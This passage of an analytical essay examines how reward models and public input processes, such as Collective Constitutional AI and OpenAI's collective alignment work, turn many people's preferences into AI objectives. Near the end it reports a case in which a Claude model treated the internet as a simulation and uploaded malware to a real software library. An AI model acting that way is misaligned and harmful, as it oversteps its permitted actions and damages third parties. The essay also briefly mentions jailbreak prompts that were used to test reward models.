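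So the highest reward goes to a reply that nobody ranks first. The fit also gives A, B and C the same score, although no annotator is indifferent between any two of them. The majority preferences among these three replies form a cycle, which scores on a single scale cannot represent.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each reply. In an idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the four replies start equally likely, M's probability rises from 25 per cent to 40 per cent when β is 1, and to 91 per cent when β is 5.

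One could defend M as a sensible compromise. The Borda count generally favours replies that most people find acceptable over those that divide them, though critics complain that this rewards blandness.

The result is harder to defend in another case. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. On average, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons, B wins 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C wins 0.4. With C's reward set at zero, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model therefore predicts that people will choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of the annotators prefer B to A.

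B leads only because C was included. If the company had never shown anyone C, A's reward would have been about 0.41 higher than B's. Yet C might be B with a spelling mistake, which would explain why everyone ranks it immediately below B. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues discuss how such near-duplicates can distort rewards. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that have many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how to measure closeness.

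The result also depends on when the pooling happens. According to the same survey, many developers first record the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority. Here a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so a reward model fitted to these labels would put A first. (When one side wins every comparison, the best fit pushes the rewards apart without limit, so developers need to penalise large rewards.)

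Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent all claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, and A would come first. But like the members of Moen's tenure committee, they would need some idea of how the others would answer.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If a reward model can give each reply any score, the fit never reverses a unanimous preference, because the Borda count never does. But a real reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates each reward from the reply's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features. It proves that a large class of fitting methods, including Bradley-Terry, can then give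 one reply a higher reward than another that every annotator prefers.

Their proof is easier to follow if we name the features. Suppose reply a has 3 units of detail and 2 of warmth, b has 2 and 2, and c has 1 and 1. Sixty per cent of annotators like both features equally, so they rank the replies a, b, c. The rest dislike detail and do not care about warmth, so their ranking is c, b, a. The best fit to the pooled rankings gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero.

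Each reply now gets a nearly identical copy. The copies of a and b have 0.01 units less detail, while c′, the copy of c, has 0.99 units of detail and 1.02 of warmth. Everyone prefers c′ to c, because the majority gains more from the added warmth than it loses from the reduced detail, and the minority prefers less detail. But the new comparisons barely change the reward model's weights. Detail still has a positive weight and warmth a weight near zero, so the model gives c a higher reward than c′.

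The employees' unanimous opposition to the pay sacrifice had no effect because they voted only on the premises. Here, the company asked every annotator to compare c with c′, and they all gave the same answer.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When annotators disagree, large weights fit badly with one side or the other, so the fit has only a limited amount of weight to distribute. Most of it goes to differences that are large or come up often. Since c and c′ are so similar, ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

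Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist even with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. They also prove that weighted sums respect unanimous preferences under certain assumptions, including that the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which replies to compare. Ge and colleagues design a different rule that never reverses a unanimous preference, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that reverses them less often than the standard linear fit.

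These theorems show that reversals are possible but don't show that they are common. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the weights instead of holding them fixed. They also doubt that perfect unanimity is likely in practice, but they think the failure matters because every standard voting rule would respect a unanimous preference.

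### Falling short of average welfare

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often after training.

Suppose information about the grant is worth 1 to the 30 per cent of customers who need it and nothing to the rest, while the other content is worth 0.2 to the rest and nothing to that 30 per cent. The average value is then 0.30 for information about the grant and 0.14 for the other content. But comparisons record only which reply people prefer, not how much it matters to them.

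People's choices do contain some information about how much they care, because they choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person chooses between two replies with the probability σ(η × the difference in their value to that person), where η measures how consistently people choose what is better for them. If η is 5, those who need the grant choose the information about it 99 per cent of the time, and the others choose it 27 per cent of the time. The grant information wins 49 per cent of comparisons overall, so the other content still gets the higher reward.

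Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by dividing the best average value a model could achieve by the average it does achieve. In this example, the ratio is 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1. They assume that each user values a reply at between 0 and 1, and ask how large the ratio can become in the worst case.

If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, or about 2.5 when η is 5. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about η when η is large, and at most some multiple of η². Nash learning from human feedback, which instead trains a model to do well in comparisons with any rival model, achieves the best possible guarantee of about η/2.

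Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original. This constraint does not make the worst case for Nash learning any worse, when the result is compared with the best model that stays equally close. But the worst case for RLHF then grows at least exponentially with η, and it can have no limit if the choice of one reply for a comparison affects the choice of the other.

A real company may do much better than the worst case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rewards rank replies by average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every reply. But they prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a higher average is not always an improvement.

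An objective that is bad for most users could still be somebody's end, just as the club could aim at a disastrous summer programme. But the work on welfare suggests that the reward model may describe preferences that no actual user has. Gölz and colleagues say that it represents a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons.

### How much training still uses human comparisons

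Coyne still described RLHF as the dominant alignment method in 2026, but he also identified a major new trend towards AI feedback, in which a language model rather than a person ranks the replies. This is much cheaper, and he reports that early studies found it worked about as well as human feedback, or better. In one version, Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model judges which replies fit them best. Neither Coyne nor Halpern and colleagues estimate how much of a current model's training relies on human comparisons, and the share may differ between companies.

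Replacing annotators with written principles does not avoid aggregation. Halpern and colleagues note that a set of written principles is itself the product of combining different views. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as voters, so that helpfulness might "vote" for one reply and harmlessness for another. The same theorems apply, although nobody would think that helpfulness and harmlessness were a group with an aim. We therefore can't tell from the calculation alone whether an objective is the annotators' end.

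### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three ways of understanding what annotators contribute.

On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. If the designers think an annotator got something wrong, they have no reason not to overrule her. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT under this model, because its researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. The researchers preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time.

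On the evidence model, annotators' answers give the designers reason to believe something about a matter of fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or about what some community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne sees this model in Anthropic's research from the same year. Anthropic largely let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement with its researchers.

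On the authority model, annotators' answers give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not the answers are correct. Coyne does not think a single annotator can have this authority, but a random or representative group might if the designers consent to it. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

The models lead to different ways of running the process.

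| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| Instructions | Ask what fits company policy | Ask what is true, given what they know | Ask what most people would think | Ask what the system should be able to do |
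| Validation | Check answers against the designers' own | Check whether annotators agree | Do not require agreement | Do not require agreement |
| Aggregation | Usually take the majority's answer | Usually take the majority's answer | Keep the share on each side | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The last row matters in the case where 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. If the annotators are trying to imitate the designers, the company can treat the 40 per cent as mistaken and record only that A is better, which puts A first. If they are reporting their community's views, the company also wants to know what the 40 per cent think, so it can keep the shares and fit the rewards to them, which puts B first. The same answers can therefore produce different objectives depending on what the company thinks the annotators are doing.

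Coyne argues that the models often clash. A company cannot treat annotators as independent representatives if it selects them for agreeing with its designers. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, because we may respect a jury's verdict both for its likely accuracy and for how the jurors were chosen. He recommends a separate process for each kind of question. For example, designers could decide on a chatbot's tone but seek the public's authority on whether it should take sides in political controversies.

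### The conditions applied to annotators

The five conditions for an output to be a group's end were membership, acceptance, a question about aims, consistency and uptake. On the extension model, the annotators answer a question about what somebody else wants, and the designers decide whether to accept the answers and what to do with them. An annotator is like an assistant who drafts letters in her manager's style. She may be trying to do it well, but the manager decides what the letters are meant to achieve.

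Annotators who judge facts are more like a jury. If they find that a reply recommends a dangerous dose, they have not set themselves an aim. Unlike the employees who voted on the pay sacrifice, they have not agreed on what will follow from their answers. The company decides what action to take on their findings.

Evidence about a community's views is like the swimming pool poll. The community's members haven't agreed to treat the result as a decision, so a company that acts on it is only taking their advice.

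Only the authority model could satisfy all five conditions for the annotators themselves. Suppose a company recruits a representative panel, tells its members that their answers will determine how the chatbot behaves, and promises to follow them. If the panel accepts this arrangement and considers what the chatbot should do, it meets the membership and acceptance conditions, as well as the condition that the question be about aims. The company could provide uptake by training the chatbot on the panel's answers, much as officials carry out a town's decisions.

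The panel's ranking would automatically be consistent, because a reward model gives every reply a number and a ranking by number cannot contain a cycle, however much the annotators disagree. But the condition of consistency also requires the group to have some way of repairing conflicts. If the panel's objective ranked c above c′, its members would need a way to find this out and correct it.

Ordinary annotation falls well short of this. Someone who compares replies for an hourly wage may have no more interest in the result than the customer who fills in a survey to get a discount. Other annotators may care a lot about how the chatbot behaves, but we cannot tell from their answers which ones do, or whether they would regard an unfaithful reward model as a failure.

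Annotators may not be answering the same question. Coyne mentions that the InstructGPT project instructed them to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could take this to mean by the company's policy, by her own standards or by those of her community. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If some imitate the designers while others say what they want themselves, the pooled result measures neither the designers' preferences nor the annotators' own.

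Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what can happen when developers pool answers to different questions. In their dataset, annotators had picked the more helpful and honest reply in one set of comparisons and the more harmless reply in another. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25 per cent for a model trained on both.

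Nobody had asked the annotators how much harm was acceptable in exchange for a more helpful reply. The trade-off in the combined model came from the mixture of data and the fitting method. A developer who knew this might accept the trade-off or change it, but it would be odd to say the annotators had been aiming at it.

### Whose objective is it?

The most natural view is that the pooled objective is the developer's end, built from other people's answers. The developer chooses the replies, the question, the annotators and the pooling rule, trains the model on the result, and starts again if the model behaves badly. The developer is like the farmers' cooperative, whose barley was not an end of the buyers and sellers who set the price.

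One objection is that the developer may not have chosen the objective in any serious sense. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that training on preferences can amount to a Borda count even when the developer intends to stay neutral about how to aggregate them. The developer may never have heard of the Borda count and may not know which replies it will favour.

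The developer can still have the procedural end that its chatbot should produce whatever replies the reward model scores highly. It also uses those scores to change how the chatbot behaves, whereas an honest bank that submits an estimate for LIBOR stops once it has the number.

But the developer's end need not include everything the reward model scores highly. Suppose the developer discovers that c scores higher than c′ although every annotator prefers c′. If it treats this as a fault and fixes it, it was aiming at a model people prefer, and the reversal was a defect in its means. If it decides that the extra detail is good for sales and leaves the scores unchanged, the reversal may become part of its aim. Some features of a pooled objective may be nobody's end until somebody notices them.

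Coyne argues for the authority model, against the view that annotators only supply inputs. The first of three objections he considers is that authority belongs to parents and legal systems, not to people comparing replies on a screen. He answers that by "authority" he means only the ability to give others reasons that are somewhat binding whether or not the person giving them is right, and that people can do this without issuing commands.

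Another objection is that annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmful, which seems to give the designers only a reason to believe something about the reply. Coyne answers that many cases are too hard or open-ended for this description to fit. A company that just asks annotators which reply they prefer is not necessarily asking for evidence.

He may be right about that, but a question can seek something other than evidence without inviting the people asked to decide. A waiter who asks diners which of two puddings they prefer may just be curious. Whether their answers have authority depends on what the restaurant has agreed to do with them.

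The remaining objection is that the designers set up the process and the annotators answer to them, so the annotators can't have authority over the designers. Coyne replies that organisations can delegate authority, even to bodies that supervise them. Governments, for example, create agencies and then let them make decisions independently. Designers could similarly choose the questions and the aggregation method, then let the annotators answer without interference.

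This reply shows that annotators could have authority. But a government usually needs a public act to overrule an independent agency, whereas a company that can drop annotators whose answers it dislikes, or quietly retrain the model, has not given up much control. Coyne himself says that designers seldom consent explicitly to the annotators' authority. One of his examples of the authority model is "jury learning", a method that lets a developer choose which groups of annotators determine a result and in what proportions. That choice gives the developer a great deal of power over the result, even if the developer chooses fairly.

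Even if the annotators had real authority, that would not make the objective their end. When two neighbours ask an arbitrator where to build a fence, her decision gives them a reason to build it there, but she need not care whether they build it at all. The neighbours are the ones who aim to build it there. A company could likewise be bound by its annotators' answers and still be the only one aiming at the result.

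The comparison with a legislature also leaves out the final vote on the whole text, which Ekins's account of legislative intent depends on. Annotators see two replies at a time and never vote on the fitted rewards or the behaviour they produce. A company that wanted its annotators to be more like a legislature could show them how the trained model behaves, tell them how the others had answered, and let them send the model back for revision.

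There can be good reasons not to do this. Coyne thinks that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, and that it may be better for them to remain fully responsible for the harm their models cause. But he objects to a company keeping control while claiming to defer to others. If it screens annotators for agreement with its own staff and then tells the public that the people decided, it may seem to have passed on some of the blame for a harmful reply when it still bears most of it.

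## AI specifications drawn from public votes and deliberation

A written specification is easier to take responsibility for than a reward model, because people can read it, object to particular clauses and accept or reject the whole. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked the public what their specifications should contain, but in the two exercises described below, one by each company, participants judged only individual pieces, not the whole.

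### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became a specification.

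A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because their pilots without this filter had attracted confused submissions. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.)

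The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements. They also removed some describing behaviour that they thought training on principles could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement s received the score

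GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where each factor is the estimated share of that group who agree. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores 0.36. One with 65 per cent support in both has the same average but scores 0.42. The measure therefore favours statements that both groups accept, and a large group cannot easily impose its views on a small one.

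Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two replies, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the resulting 75 principles next to the company's 58. About half the ideas overlap, but the public text puts more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

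The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

However, the model with the public constitution was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group on a test that compares a model's answers to political survey questions with those of Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If they are right, the result is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which people can want without being impartial themselves. Their votes on how a chatbot should behave revealed this preference, which a survey of their political opinions would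 have missed.

### A text that nobody voted for as a whole

The public constitution came together much as the club's summer programme did. Participants voted on separate statements, and Huang and colleagues describe no step in which anyone outside the project saw and approved the finished text. The average participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, or roughly a seventh.

A package of statements can lack support even if each statement passes a high cut-off. If the two groups agree equally, a statement needs the support of about 85 per cent of each to reach 0.723. The other 15 per cent may disagree or pass. If different people withhold agreement each time, seven statements at this level are enough for every participant to have withheld it from at least one, since seven times 15 is 105. If all 75 principles were at this level, the average person would have withheld agreement from about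 eleven.

The real text was probably more popular than this. For half of the 275 statements, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by at least 75 percentage points. Most participants might well have approved the whole constitution if they had seen it, but this is a guess, and it depends on how strongly they felt about the principles they disliked. Huang and colleagues did not ask about that and gave every principle the same weight.

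Some of the principles also conflict. One is that the model should choose the reply most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Another is that it should avoid replies that explain how to commit unlawful acts. Someone might agree with both when reading them separately. But the model can't satisfy both if a user asks how to hot-wire a car, and the votes do not show which one the participants would give up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

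Anthropic's developers chose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness themselves, and no participant had voted on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that early versions of the models responded to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful replies. The team found that its training data gave too much weight to harmlessness, and it sensibly reduced that weight after people had tested the models.

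The rule for selecting statements also excluded the most divisive questions. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included in the constitution. Leaving them out makes the text easier to accept, but a chatbot will still have to respond when a user asks about a policy where individual liberty and the common good conflict.

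### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes it made to the specification that February. OpenAI reported on another exercise in August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. The company also had a language model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and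 conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of support for the document than it may seem. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's partly for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec's wording. A person can also like the replies that a document recommends and still object to its principles.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a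 chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set others aside because of its principles or practical difficulties. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the updates included guidance on political content. The reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when comparing single replies, such as a permissive rule allowing manipulation on a huge scale. OpenAI says that proposals to change its highest-priority rules were less likely to succeed.

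There is a good case for such a review. A participant who sees one persuasive message about a tax may find it harmless, then reasonably change her mind on learning that someone could send ten million such messages, each tailored to its reader. But OpenAI did not take the wider considerations back to the participants or check the final proposals with them. It says that it would need to ask them directly about the proposed changes and their effects to find out whether it had understood them correctly.

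### Who wrote the specifications now in force

Public votes have had only a small part in the specifications that companies use. At the time of the Polis exercise, Claude relied on a constitution that Anthropic employees had put together. Anthropic used the full public text only in a research model, but according to its Claude 3 model card (2024), it added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who says he helped write it, discusses such documents in a talk at Yale Law School, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

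The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders, including a judge from California and a Vatican official, reviewed the new text of Anthropic's constitution. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic has been open that its constitution does not flow "from the governed". Reviewers can improve a document a great deal, but consulting them is different from holding a vote.

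OpenAI's employees also decide what goes into the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company keeps revising the document as it learns from use and feedback, and mentions collective alignment as one way it is investing in public feedback.

Models do not always behave as these documents require. Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Mythos 5, a Claude model, wrongly treated the internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the audience at Harvard that he would not claim Claude always follows the constitution. He suggested a competition to find violations so that the company could improve its guidance. He treats violations as failures and looks for ways to prevent them, as one would expect people to do with their own ends. This is good evidence that the constitution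 expresses ends of Anthropic's, whoever else may share them.

### Choosing principles as a multi-winner election

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that the Polis exercise's method of selecting principles offers no formal guarantees and does not use established results about voting. They propose treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, like the election of a committee, with principles as the candidates and the winning set as the constitution.

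Suppose 100 people are choosing ten principles. Sixty care most about free expression and approve the same ten principles. The other forty care most about preventing harm and approve a different ten. If the ten principles with the most approvals win, they all come from the majority's list. Group-aware consensus gives all twenty a score of zero, because one group or the other rejects each of them. A proportional rule would choose six from the majority's list and four from the minority's.

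Extended justified representation is one of several definitions of proportionality in research on multi-winner voting. Suppose n people choose k principles. If at least ℓn/k people all approve the same ℓ principles, then at least one of them must approve ℓ or more of the winning principles. In the example, n is 100 and k is 10, so a group of forty is large enough for four principles. A constitution made up entirely of the majority's principles breaks this rule, because nobody in the minority approves any of them.

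In their general discussion of fairness, Bachmann and colleagues describe the idea that a group with a given share of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that share of the decisions. They do not choose a particular guarantee for constitutions.

Proportionality has a drawback here that it does not have in a parliament. Members elected by rival groups can bargain with each other, write compromises and vote on the result, whereas six principles that favour free expression and four that favour preventing harm would simply go into the same document. The two statements about liberty and the common good that fell short in the Polis exercise, for example, might both have been elected under a proportional rule. More people would find something of theirs in the text, but it would probably contain more conflicts, and somebody would still have to decide how the model should handle them.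 Halpern and colleagues likewise note in their survey that resolving conflicts among principles takes discretion.

So a proportional constitution could be fairer than the one Anthropic and its partner produced and still be one that nobody would have chosen. A guarantee of proportionality limits how badly the selection can neglect a group, but it does not make the selected principles something the voters are trying to achieve together.

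Bachmann and colleagues also suggest a way to test the finished system. They represent it as a function f that takes a prompt X and the preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n stakeholders. If f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) always equals f(X), the system treats all stakeholders equally by ignoring them all, so equal treatment alone is a weak standard. Researchers could instead compare the replies with and without public input. If the stakeholders prefer the replies made without it, something has gone wrong between the vote and the finished system.

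### Returning a text to the people who shaped it

Some researchers have used language models to write a single text from many people's opinions and then let those people judge it. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write down an opinion on a question of public policy. A language model drafts several statements that might express their common ground, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select drafts for the members to see. The members rate and rank the selected drafts, criticize the leading one in writing, and then judge revised versions.

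The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time over one that a human mediator wrote from the same kind of material. Participants' views also tended to converge during the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample produced similar results.

The 56 per cent figure measures which of two statements people preferred. Someone can prefer one statement to another without accepting either, so the figure does not show that 56 per cent adopted the machine's statement as their position. The members' ratings of how much they agreed with a statement come closer to measuring endorsement.

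In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues look for a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, rather than one text that suits everybody. They use a language model to write new statements and to predict how well each one represents each person. With five statements, each should speak for about a fifth of the participants, and there should be no missing statement that would represent every member of a group that size far better. In a trial with 100 US residents about how chatbots should adapt to their users, more than four in five said the list represented them well. But a list of five different opinions does not settle what a chatbot should do, so a company would still have to pick one, combine them, or offer several versions of its product.

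People often ratify texts that none of them drafted. Two tenants who sign a lease that an agent copied from a template have both accepted it, and most citizens who vote on a new constitution wrote none of it. People can ratify a text whether a committee, a clerk or a language model wrote it.

It matters whether a group accepts a text as an opinion or as an aim. Tenants who tell an agent that a lease is clear and fair are not yet renting the flat. Similarly, the groups in the Habermas Machine experiments judged statements about what their country should do, but nothing was going to happen if they agreed, so their endorsement shows only that they shared an opinion. The same procedure could produce a ratified aim if a housing cooperative used it to write its rules and its members then voted to live by them.

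Whoever controls the drafting also has some of the power that the trustees' chair had over the order of votes. Members can reject a draft, but they cannot choose one that the system never produced. A vague draft may also be the easiest to agree on. Everybody can endorse a statement that a chatbot should "respect its users", even if one person thinks this means obeying them and another thinks it means telling them when they are wrong. They would then agree on the words without sharing an aim. One safeguard would be to show people, before they vote, how a model trained on the text behaves in difficult cases. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar for the earlier stage, when people are still proposing principles.

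### Aggregation and its alternatives

The philosopher Iason Gabriel discussed several ways of choosing values for AI in a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. One is to keep combining everyone's preferences into a ranking that guides the system. Another is for people to choose principles democratically, such as by discussion and voting. Huang and colleagues report that he thinks the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the one true moral theory. They present their own exercise as a possible step towards this, since a person who dislikes some of the principles may still be content with how the group chose them.

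If a system updated its objective every night from people's latest preferences, it could end up with an objective that none of them had heard of, let alone agreed to. A principle that people have chosen stays the same until they revise it, so they can know about it, plan around it and complain when the system departs from it. But choosing principles democratically usually involves a vote, which again aggregates preferences, this time about the principles.

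In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose moving further away from aggregation. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those norms. They doubt that a weighted sum of preferences, the kind of objective that Harsanyi's theorem has encouraged, is the right aim for a system that serves many people. Similarly, we expect a human interpreter to translate accurately and keep confidences, not to calculate what would best satisfy everyone in the room. People who disagree about almost everything else can accept those rules.

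This is an attractive way to limit how much people have to agree on. Its bearing on group ends depends on whether they actually agree. If people negotiate a norm and undertake to uphold it, it may well become a collective end of theirs. If it is only a norm they could agree on, somebody has to work out what they would accept. Suppose a landlord bans drilling after ten at night because all her tenants would have agreed to the ban. The rule may be justified, but keeping the building quiet is so far her end, not one the tenants are pursuing together.

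Vincent Conitzer and colleagues defend aggregation in a 2024 paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Training one model on people's conflicting feedback will combine their views somehow. Conitzer and colleagues argue that it is better to choose the method deliberately and know its properties. Voting theory can help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Bachmann and colleagues explain that one of the paper's proposals is to build voting rules into reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers now usually resolve disagreements only implicitly.

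Critics can accept this and still deny that preferences are the right basis for a specification. According to Bachmann and colleagues, a growing number of writers argue that alignment needs to leave room for deliberation, moral disagreement and values that change as people discuss them. A vote may record opinions that the voters would have given up if they had talked to each other. OpenAI's participants, for example, judged sexual content without having to weigh the safety of children or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

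Conitzer and colleagues can reply, with good reason, that discussion often ends in disagreement. If a norm needs everyone's consent, a single objector can keep the existing rule in place, and that rule is usually whatever the company prefers. A group that has talked for as long as it can still needs a way to decide. The two positions can be combined, because a voting rule can itself be one of the norms that people agree on. The participants would then have the procedural end that Miller describes, and the voting theorist's guarantees would give them reasons to choose one rule over another. A rule that a company picks for them does not give them that end, however good its properties.

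### Which group, and who was bound

The five conditions for an output to be a group's end give different results for these exercises. The table includes a proposal by the legal writer Kevin Frazier, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), for a council of 100 randomly selected citizens. They would train for three months, serve for two years and choose three complete constitutions from candidates put forward by AI companies, research organisations and public submissions with at least 100,000 signatures. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that set this condition.

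| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI, August 2025 | Habermas Machine | Frazier's proposed council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Small groups in Britain | 100 citizens |
| Acceptance | They offered input but made no commitment | The company kept the decision | There was nothing to commit to | Members take on the task of deciding |
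| Question about aims | Yes, how an AI should behave | Partly, as they ranked replies | Yes, but about public policy | Yes, which texts should apply |
| Consistency | The model handles conflicts | Staff handle conflicts | The group judges one revised text | Later councils can amend the texts |
| Uptake | One research model, and one principle added to Claude's constitution | Some changes to the Model Spec | None | Federal purchasing |
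| Vote on the whole text | No | No | On a short statement | Yes |

The Polis participants come closer to having a collective end than ordinary annotators do, because the instructions told them that their answers would lead to rules for training an AI. Some probably cared about those rules. But they never learned what set of rules the others had accepted as a whole, and they could not notice or correct a model that departed from that set. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the exercise as a pilot, and nothing in it obliged Anthropic to use the results in its products.

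Crediting the text to the American people would also be a mistake. A representative sample can show what a nation thinks, as the swimming pool poll showed what the town thought, but the other 250 million or so adults had not agreed to let the sample decide for them. Huang and colleagues say they want to avoid strong claims about the will of the US public.

The participants in OpenAI's exercise came from so many countries that it is hard to say what group they would be acting for. ChatGPT users are one candidate, but they had not appointed these people or accepted their answers as a decision. On Coyne's account, participants can have authority only if the designers agree to be bound, and OpenAI reserved the right to reject their proposals. The updated rules are therefore OpenAI's own ends, formed partly on the public's advice. That advice may make the rules better, and perhaps more legitimate.

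Members of Frazier's council, by contrast, would vote on complete texts and know that their choice had consequences. That choice could be an end that the council holds, even if some members had preferred another constitution. It would bind the government's purchasing, but developers could still refuse and give up the contracts. A law that dictated a constitution's contents directly would also run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*

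It is harder to say whether the council's end would also be the country's. A country could aim at a certain kind of AI through its council, much as Bratman's company acts through its sales committee. To do so, its officials would have to keep checking whether the models they bought followed the chosen text, and act when a model did not.
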